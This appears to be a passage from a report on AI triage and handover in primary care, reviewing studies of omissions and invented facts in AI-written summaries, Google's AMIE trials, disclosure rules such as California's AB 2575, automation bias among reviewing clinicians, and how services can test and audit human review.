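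The model handover also separates what the woman typed from what the practice's records contain. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested combining such sources in a simulated task that drew on the demands of healthcare work. They merged computer logs with participants' own reports of 13 half-finished tasks. By the researchers' scoring, the merged reports contained more useful information than the participants' reports and about a third as much misinformation. Most of the remaining errors were things participants had misremembered and that couldn't be checked against the logs. The researchers recommend keeping statements that can't be checked word for word and marking them as unverified. When they used a newer model, simply giving it both sources worked about as well as their more elaborate method. Nobody had to finish a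 task using the reports, so the study didn't test whether they help the person taking over.

### Omissions and invented facts in AI-written summaries

Hospitals have tested AI-written handovers more than general practices have. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, an early open model, to write notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians rated the AI's note and the physician's original note for each of 50 patients. The AI notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 for safety, and the physicians' notes averaged 4.50. The three raters had helped to build the system, so bias against it is unlikely to explain their preference for the physicians' notes.

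The AI notes contained few invented facts, and the raters thought these posed little or no risk. They were more concerned about omissions, judging in 8.7% of ratings that gaps in the AI note could cause a serious safety problem, one level below a threat to life, if nobody corrected the note. They gave no physician's note such a rating for completeness. These results come from an old model, so they are weak evidence about the error rates of current ones.

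Omissions have remained a problem in later tests. According to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reported 46 omissions and only five invented facts across 147 AI summaries of patients' records. The true number of omissions may be higher, because doctors can notice a missing fact only if they already know it or check the record. Invented facts can still be dangerous. One summary in that evaluation, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate".

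Error rates also depend on what researchers count. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study cited by Lin and colleagues, covered 100 visits and found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and invented content in 42%, though individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation that found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. The 42% and 1.47% figures are closer than they look because the first counts summaries and the second counts sentences. At 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one invention, assuming the errors are independent.

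Human summaries have gaps too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases. They often praised these AI summaries for not leaving out important information. But in one summary, the AI wrongly attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well.

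Software may be able to catch some omissions before a clinician reads the summary. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. Their tool checks whether an AI summary covers the 100 most important sentences. In 25 admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful. A method that used a language model to judge importance found an average of 3.3 such omissions.

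Such a tool might flag the missing jaw ache, because the woman typed it, but it couldn't flag breathlessness if nobody had asked about it. It might also rank the jaw ache as unimportant if doctors had usually left such details out of the summaries used to train it.

Buyers should be wary of automatic scores that measure how closely a summary resembles a reference text. Hartman and colleagues' AI notes scored higher than physicians' notes on these measures, but the raters preferred the physicians' notes. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) gives an example of an AI summary that described a patient's abnormally high blood pressure as normal. The sentence was fluent and on topic, so it could still have scored well.

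### Google's AMIE studies

AMIE is a language-model system from Google that interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that takes a patient's history but must not give personal medical advice. It writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, and a physician edits both and decides whether to send the message. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on personal medical advice.

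AMIE covered 64.2% of the red flags on the scenario writers' lists, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask about every item, and the clinicians had no training in taking a history by text while withholding advice. The researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

Invented or misremembered content was less common in AMIE's notes (12.5%) than in those of the physicians (21%) or the nurses and assistants (14.3%). But one of AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and included an argument that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. If the woman's jaw ache were left out, the GP would lack a symptom and could also read an argument that depends on its absence.

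The overseeing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their screen let them only send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. In interviews, they said they wanted more ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient directly. For the woman, the GP would need a button that rings her and another that calls an ambulance. The study couldn't measure the harm of waiting for approval because the patients were played by actors, whose condition couldn't worsen during the wait.

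*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinic gave the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see them. The study had no comparison group. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it.

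A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety. With 100 patients, this result is still compatible with a true rate of safety stops of about 3%. Physicians did interject three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. Without them, AMIE would have had to manage the first two situations alone.

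The study provides little evidence about handing over emergencies. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and none went on to emergency care from the study. The researchers also excluded people seeking help with their mental health.

In 16 of the 60 surveys returned during the study, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. The system wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to email the documents. These patients still saw a clinician as planned, but in triage an unread message could mean that nobody contacts the patient.

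Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's internal reasoning and found no link between its confidence and whether its diagnosis was right. This is a reason to tell the GP why the system is unsure, as the model handover does, instead of giving a percentage.

### From trigger to closure

A transfer can fail even when the message is good, because the patient can be lost before the system sends it or after a GP has read it.

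| Step | What should happen | Possible failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule, a request or the system's doubt sends the case to a clinician | The patient leaves before answering the question that would have triggered it | Ask about red flags first, and review unfinished forms that contain one |
| Message | The handover reaches a queue that someone is watching | The software drops it, or it arrives in an unwatched inbox | Compare the cases sent with the cases received, and alert staff to any difference |
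| Acceptance | A named clinician accepts the case | Nobody does | Alert a second clinician, then give the patient more urgent advice |
| Contact | The clinician speaks to the patient | She doesn't answer | Follow a written rule based on how urgent her case is |
| Closure | The patient knows the plan, or another service has accepted her | The clinician leaves a voicemail and closes the case | Keep the case open until she or the other service confirms |

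The GP should have to accept the case by pressing a button that puts their name on it. Opening the message shouldn't count. If nobody has accepted by 9.15, the system can alert Dr Evans. If nobody has by 9.20, the safest default is to tell the woman to ring 999 and have a member of staff phone her to make sure she has seen the instruction.

When a patient can't be reached, the response should fit the risk. Someone with a mild rash can get a text and another call the next day. For a possible heart attack, two missed calls within a few minutes could justify sending an ambulance. The crew needs the patient's current location, and the address in her record won't help if she is staying with her daughter. The app should confirm her location and phone number before it asks anything else.

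Abandoned forms are harder to interpret. A patient may have stopped because she felt better, lost patience, rang 999 or became too ill to type. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, 14 of the 114 patients who began a session didn't complete it as planned. Seven had technical problems or departed from the study's procedures, five encountered system failures, and two were found to be ineligible. A physician was on a video call with the patients, but with an ordinary app, nobody is there to notice that a patient has gone. A practice that intends to read unfinished answers should tell patients so at the start and contact anyone who stopped after reporting a red flag.

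A practice that closes at 6.30pm has to decide whether patients can still use its app's form at 11pm. Turning the form off avoids unread messages, but the woman then needs clear directions to a service that is open. If the form stays on, the practice should tell her before she starts that nobody there will read her answers until morning. The app should still check for red flags and send urgent cases to a night service that has agreed to take them. Until that service accepts her, she is in the same position as a patient whose GP hasn't opened the message, and Dr Evans has gone home, so the practice needs a named person for the night as well.

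### A live transfer or a telephone number

In a live transfer, the system keeps the patient connected until a clinician joins the conversation. In signposting, it gives her a number and she has to make the call herself. Some patients are lost at each step of that process. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of patients ring the number, 80% of those get an answer, and 90% of those stay on the line long enough to explain the problem. Only about half of the patients would then get help, although the service could record that it had signposted all of them.

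The difference between giving a patient a phone number and transferring him live matters most in a mental health crisis. A man may type late at night that he doesn't want to be alive tomorrow. If the system gives him a crisis number, he has to decide to ring, wait in a queue, speak aloud where others in the house may hear him, and tell a stranger what he has just typed. In a live transfer, a crisis worker reads his messages and joins the same chat. The system keeps replying until the worker has greeted him and he has answered.

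A live transfer can fail too. There may be no worker free, or the man may close the app when he learns that a person is about to join. If the system connects people without asking, some may hide such thoughts next time, so it should normally ask first and let the man choose between chat and a call. If he is in immediate danger, the service may have to send help without his agreement, and a human should make that decision.

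If nobody is free, the system should tell him how long the wait is, give him the number and keep trying to find a worker. Talking to a chatbot in the meantime may help him, but the service shouldn't record this as contact with a clinician. False alarms, such as a transfer triggered by "this headache is killing me", will leave the workers less time for him.

A service can't avoid the problem by declaring that its app isn't for mental health. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with mental health concerns, but one got through because the reason recorded for the visit didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss. The suicide helpline banner in ChatGPT Health appeared unpredictably in the Mount Sinai test, and even when it worked, it only pointed users to a helpline.

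Therabot, a mental health chatbot, comes closer to a live transfer. Staff monitored all of its replies and contacted patients when a reply was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern, according to Brodeur and colleagues. Vedadi and colleagues write that conversations could reach a human clinician within minutes. A service can promise this only if it has staff on duty, including at night.

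### Services that use AI intake

Some services reduce the need for handover by involving a clinician from the start. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the telehealth company Alan assigns every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, to a GP, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over at any point. The GP already has the case when something goes wrong, although 15 minutes is a long time to wait during a heart attack. Mo excludes high-risk conversations, and the number of available GPs limits how many patients it can serve.

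K Health, another telehealth company, uses a chatbot to take the history and suggest possible diagnoses and treatments. Clinicians then review the transcript and deal with the patient themselves, an arrangement closer to the NHS App tool. In the Oxford trial, a trained receptionist will help patients who can't use the app, according to the University of Oxford. This could improve the handover as well as access, because a receptionist on the phone may hear that a patient is short of breath.

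There is still little evidence on how AI handover affects patients. Neither AMIE study compared patient outcomes after AI and human handovers, nor did Hartman and colleagues. Other recent work also assesses only the quality of the text. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked physicians to compare AI and human one-sentence summaries for 99 emergency visits. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* tested models on sorting invented nursing handovers into the parts of SBAR, and states that it didn't test clinical outcomes.

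A service could begin to fill this gap with its own records. It could count how many cases a clinician accepted before the deadline and how many patients nobody reached, then check which of them went to hospital in the following days.

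## Whether a reviewing clinician catches the system's errors

In the model handover, a fixed rule about jaw pain overrode the system's rating. If no such rule exists, the GP sees the woman's message under the heading "stomach upset" and has to decide how far to trust it. That takes some knowledge of the system as well as the patient. A manufacturer could fit the main facts on one page, as in this invented example:

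| Item | What the GP would read |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggests how urgently a practice should see an adult. Not for children or pregnant patients. |
| Tested on | 2,000 patients at three practices, 80 of whom had emergencies |
| Errors | Rated 10 of the 80 emergencies as non-urgent: 4 of 60 in people without diabetes, 6 of 20 in people with it |
| Known failure | Often misses heart attacks that cause no chest pain |
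| Override | You may change any rating without asking permission |

One emergency in eight was missed overall, but the rate was 30% among patients with diabetes. That rate comes from only 20 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Even 12% would be a good reason to open the woman's record before approving the pharmacy.

### Information for clinicians

Several laws and proposals cover facts like these. Under most of them, the information goes to the organisation that buys the system, which is then left to tell the GP.

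| Rule | Who informs whom | What about | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider informs the organisation using the system | Intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups | Applies with the other high-risk duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US health-record rule (HTI-1) | Developers of certified record software inform their customers | 31 items, including intended use, training data, performance and uses to avoid | Compliance date January 2025; a proposal of December 2025 would remove the items |
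| FDA guidance on decision support (January 2026) | The developer informs the clinician | The basis for each recommendation | A condition for escaping device regulation, not a general duty |
| California SB 503 | The developer informs the health organisation | Intended uses, risks, training data and evaluation | From January 2027, for systems with a known or foreseeable risk of bias |
| UK National Commission | Manufacturers inform users | Details still to come | The government has accepted the recommendations, but they are not yet law |

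The HTI-1 rule covers predictive tools that a developer supplies with its certified record software, so a separate triage app can fall outside it. HTI-5, a proposal from the same federal health department that wrote the rule, would remove the rule's list of required information. American hospitals would then have to obtain that information by contract.

In the United States, where the FDA regulates medical devices, some software for health professionals is exempt by statute if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains what such a review needs, including details of the software's logic, the data behind it and any patient information that is missing. Software for time-critical decisions has difficulty meeting this condition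 because the clinician may have no time for a review. Apps that advise patients directly can't use the exemption. The condition requires that a clinician be able to check the recommendations, but a GP with 60 messages waiting may not do so.

In Britain, the National Commission recommended user-centred design and transparency for the people who use devices, according to HTN. In its summary *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve expects manufacturers to provide more transparency through model cards (standard fact sheets about a system) and labels that are updated as the product changes. The Commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people behave when they use a product. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed that proposal in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Such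 advice could matter more than extra documentation, because it could lead a manufacturer to test whether GPs notice the warning about diabetes.

### What happened to California's AB 2575

The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) describes the March 2026 version of an American bill, which would have required health organisations to disclose 12 items to anyone who used an AI tool or viewed its output. The items included the intended patients, known risks, training data, the validation process and a notice of the right to override. Clinicians would have had to receive this information when using the tool, with "ample time" to review it. The list closely resembled the federal one, but it asked for "qualitative measures of performance", so clinicians might not have been given error rates.

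Twelve items with every output would have been far too much for a GP who reads 96 messages a day. By late April the bill instead required a written notice to each user, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Legislators later dropped the notice too. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), contains no duty to inform clinicians, although GovBuddy's summary still describes one.

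The final bill would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding or relying on an AI recommendation. It would also have stopped developers and health organisations from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was a "superseding cause", a later event that frees them from liability. They could still have pointed to other people's share of the fault, or to clear warnings they had given the clinic about the system's limits. This would have given them a reason to disclose those limits, though the bill would not have required them to.

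National Nurses United, a nurses' union, supported the bill as protection against nurses being made scapegoats for software. The California Hospital Association and its allies objected that it would let workers override a system without review or supervision, which could harm patients. That objection is stronger for overrides that lower a patient's urgency than for those that raise it. But the final text held workers to the normal standard of care and to their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to defer to the system.

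Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes. He signed two related bills, both of which take effect in January 2027. One of them, AB 1979, requires health organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care. It covers AI that aids decisions about the "timing of care", a phrase that fits triage.

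The documentation duty in the table comes from SB 503. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers must provide the documents at the initial sale or on request, whichever comes first, and health organisations must monitor the system for bias. The text does not require a clinic to show the documents to its clinicians, so a clinic could file the warning about diabetes with the contract, and the GP who needs it might never see it.

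### Reliance and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. A clinician who approves the woman's "stomach upset" rating could be making both errors.

A clinician who accepts a wrong rating isn't necessarily biased, though. Suppose one in 200 patients the system rates as non-urgent has an emergency. A GP who sees nothing unusual in a message is justified in relying on the rating, even though this will be wrong once in 200 times. But in the earlier example, the woman's message and record together put her risk at 10%. A GP who sees the diabetes and the jaw ache and still accepts the rating is giving the system's average performance more weight than the evidence about her.

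To measure the bias, researchers therefore need to know what clinicians would have decided without the advice. Comparing decisions made after wrong advice with those made after correct advice isn't enough, because the correct advice may have helped.

In the UK, health professionals who answered the National Commission's call for evidence said that a lack of AI training increases the risk of automation bias, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Recommendation 33 would have healthcare providers train staff to use AI, Mondaq reports. The American Nurses Association has named automation bias as a primary risk to patients and called for mandatory AI literacy, according to HIT Consultant. The association also wants nurses to remain the final accountable decision-makers, which is fair to them only if they have a realistic chance of noticing the system's errors.

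### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays, with and without AI predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which always predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points.

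Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to two groups. One group could consult correct advice from a language model on six written cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Nobody worked without advice, so part of that gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the bias.

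Experienced clinicians catch more of a system's errors, but still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the supposed AI rating was right, and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so for 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively.

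In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied a task closer to triage, judging how ill a patient is. They gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten hospital cases and asked them to recognise which patients were deteriorating. On the researchers' own measure, participants did 53% to 67% better than when working alone if the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse if the predictions were most misleading. Most participants were students, who may rely on a prediction more than a triage nurse with 20 years' experience would.

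In a similar experiment on prescribing, reported in *Automation bias* (2014), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had 26 British GPs prescribe for 20 invented patients, first alone and then with simulated computer advice that was right 70% of the time. After seeing the advice, the GPs changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. They did better overall, so a practice might reasonably accept the new errors in prescribing. In triage, that would depend on whether the new errors were missed emergencies or needless appointments.

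Clinicians can also ignore a system when it is right. In Copenhagen, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* reports that dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one in eight flagged calls was a confirmed arrest, so dispatchers had some reason to discount the alerts.

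### Explanations and confidence scores

Showing clinicians why a system reached its answer may not help them notice when the reason is bad. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the clinicians saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased models, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 points without the images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The images sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to the lungs or heart, which should have been a warning. Explanations also had little effect in Morey and colleagues' study.

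An explanation in words may work better or worse than an image. "No chest pain or breathlessness reported" is a true and plausible reason for rating the woman as non-urgent, but it would mislead a GP who didn't think of a heart attack without chest pain. The model handover's list of questions not asked would be more useful here, because it gives the GP something to check.

Showing clinicians the system's confidence may not help them catch its errors. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), members of the public predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the model's confidence led them to rely on it more when it was confident, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Clinicians may use such scores better, and a well-calibrated score should help them on uncertain cases.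 But when the system is confident and wrong, a score such as "1% risk of an emergency" gives the GP another reason to approve its decision.

### Five errors in 1,000 cases

Suppose a service triages 1,000 cases, 20 of them emergencies. The system recognises 15 of the emergencies and under-triages the other five. It also sends 25 other patients to emergency care, which leaves 960 cases rated as less urgent. Clinicians review these 960 before the patients receive any advice.

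| | No review | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors caught | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Emergencies still missed | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of all emergencies recognised | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Ratings left unchanged | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The catch rates are invented, and the last row assumes that reviewers never raise a rating needlessly. Both services could truthfully tell patients that a clinician reviewed every case, but one misses twice as many emergencies as the other.

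The hurried result is more likely, partly because reviewers have little time for each case. If one GP reviews all 960 cases in an eight-hour day, each gets 30 seconds. That is enough to read a short summary, but hardly enough to open the record that mentions the woman's diabetes. At three minutes per case, the work would take 48 hours, or a full day for six GPs. In the NHS 111 data, clinicians' calls of under five minutes also had higher odds of ending in a low rating for someone who was later admitted.

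The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts needed only the image for this task, whereas a GP in a hurry may never see the fact that should decide the case.

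Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. The reviewers here see one error in every 192 cases, and someone who approved all 960 without reading them would be right 99.5% of the time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect of rarity on mammogram readers in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They added a set of images to a clinic's normal work over nine months, so that cancers remained rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. Radiologists missed 12% when they read the same images in one batch, half of which showed cancer.

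In the experiments on wrong advice, errors were probably more common than they would be in a real service. The advice was wrong for half of the cases in the group that Qazi and colleagues gave flawed advice, and for 30% in the study of GPs. Participants who see that many errors could become suspicious, so reviewers in a real service may catch a smaller share of errors than these studies suggest. But doctors have less reason to be careful when they know a case is invented, so reviewers of real cases might instead catch a larger share.

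A reliable system may also make its reviewers less attentive. Burges Salmon's *What future UK regulation of AI in healthcare looks like now* summarises British regulatory case studies which found that people may assess a system's output differently once it has proved consistently reliable. In the example, if an update reduced the system's errors from five to four, but reviewers noticed how reliable it was and became hurried instead of careful, missed emergencies would rise from 2 to 3.2, even though a manufacturer that tested only the software would report an improvement.

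### Judging before seeing the rating

A service could hide the rating until the GP has read the message and chosen an urgency. The system would then show its rating, and any disagreement would get a second look. This prevents the GP from starting with "stomach upset" in mind, provided the screen shows the woman's own words. An AI summary that calls her symptoms "consistent with a stomach upset" would reveal the rating.

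In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore protects against bad advice but also leads clinicians to reject some good advice. In triage, a service can avoid much of that loss by acting on the more urgent of the two ratings unless a second clinician agrees to lower it.

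Whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own made less difference in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues with 70 American clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI was usually right in the trial, so it provides little evidence on whether clinicians catch rare errors.

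Judging a case before seeing the system's judgement takes time, which hurried reviewers don't have. A practice might do this only for patients with conditions that make heart attacks and infections harder to recognise, such as diabetes. It could add a random share of all cases, which would show how often GPs change a correct judgement after seeing the system's.

### Inserted test cases

A triage service could test its reviewing clinicians by adding invented patients with wrong triage ratings to the review queue. Because the service knows the correct ratings, it can measure how many errors the clinicians catch without waiting for a patient to be harmed. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

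Twenty test cases would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of reviewers in the example. Careful reviewers would catch 12 on average, and hurried ones would catch four. If the service passed reviewers who caught eight or more, it would misjudge only about 2% to 3% of each group. The tests would add about 2% to the workload, and errors would appear in one in 39 cases instead of one in 192, which might keep reviewers more alert.

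Staff should know that the service uses test cases, but not which ones. The software must stop a test from reaching an ambulance service or taking a real appointment. A harder problem is that test writers will include the failures they already know about, so reviewers could become very good at recognising heart attacks without chest pain and still miss a failure nobody has thought of. Real missed cases, with identifying details removed, therefore make better tests.

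### Random audits

An audit of randomly chosen cases can find unexpected failures and can include patients whom no clinician saw, but it has to be fairly large. A random sample of 100 of the 960 cases would miss all five errors about 58% of the time. If a service audits 600 cases over several weeks and finds no missed emergencies, it can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. A rate just under 0.5% would still mean nearly five missed emergencies in every 960 cases, so this audit wouldn't show that the system is better than the one in the example.

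The auditor shouldn't see the system's rating or the first reviewer's decision, because knowing them may lead the auditor to repeat the same mistake. For at least some of the sample, someone should also check the medical record and ring the patient a few days later, because the typed message may lack the decisive fact.

### Limits on caseload

Limiting the number of cases per clinician helps only if the service handles the remaining cases safely. In eight hours, a GP can hurry through all 960 cases and catch one error on average, or read 160 of them carefully. Careful reading catches more errors (at least 1.2 on average) if the 160 cases include at least two of the five errors. If the service picks the 160 at random, they will contain fewer than one error on average, and the GP will catch about one every two days.

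A practice should limit how many cases its clinicians review only after it has found a good way to choose them, such as red-flag rules. The remaining 800 patients would then get advice that no clinician had checked. If the practice won't accept that, it needs more reviewers. It could also set a minimum reading time, but a GP can leave a message open for three minutes while doing something else.

### What a service should measure

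Agreement between clinicians and the system is easy to count and nearly useless for this purpose. In the example, careful reviewers left 99.7% of ratings unchanged and hurried ones 99.9%. A service needs measures that respond to the difference between them:

| Measure | How to get it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong ratings that reviewers correct | Inserted test cases, and real errors that come to light later | Shows whether review works at all |
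| Correct ratings that reviewers change | Blind second opinions on a sample of overrides | A reviewer who upgrades everyone would catch every error |
| Missed emergencies among cases never escalated | Random audit, plus hospital, ambulance and death records | These patients appear in no review log |
| Reading time, and whether the reviewer opened the record | The software's own log | Gives early warning of hurried review |
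| Wait before review | Times of sending and acceptance | A correct review can come too late |

The service should break these figures down by patient group, reviewer and time of day. An average catch rate of 60% could come from 80% in the morning and 20% late in the evening. It should also report missed emergencies as a share of all emergencies (four in 20 for the hurried service), not of all cases.

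Cases that nobody escalated are the hardest to follow up. The practice can ask local hospitals which of its patients arrived as emergencies within a few days of being told to wait, but a patient who went to a hospital elsewhere or died at home may be missing from that list. Some patients on the list will have become ill after a reasonable decision, so a clinician has to read each case and judge what the system and the reviewer could have known at the time. At a rate of five missed emergencies per 1,000 cases, a practice group with 1,000 requests a day would have about 25 to find in a working week.

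Small practices can't do all this alone, and the clinicians being examined shouldn't have to organise it. The American Medical Informatics Association considers oversight by clinicians alone or by industry alone inadequate. A regional body could run the test cases, link the hospital records and compare practices that use the same product. It should also agree with the practices beforehand what happens after a bad result. For example, if reviewers catch only four of 20 test cases, the service could halve their caseload the following week and send the riskiest unreviewed patients to urgent care until the reviewers catch more.
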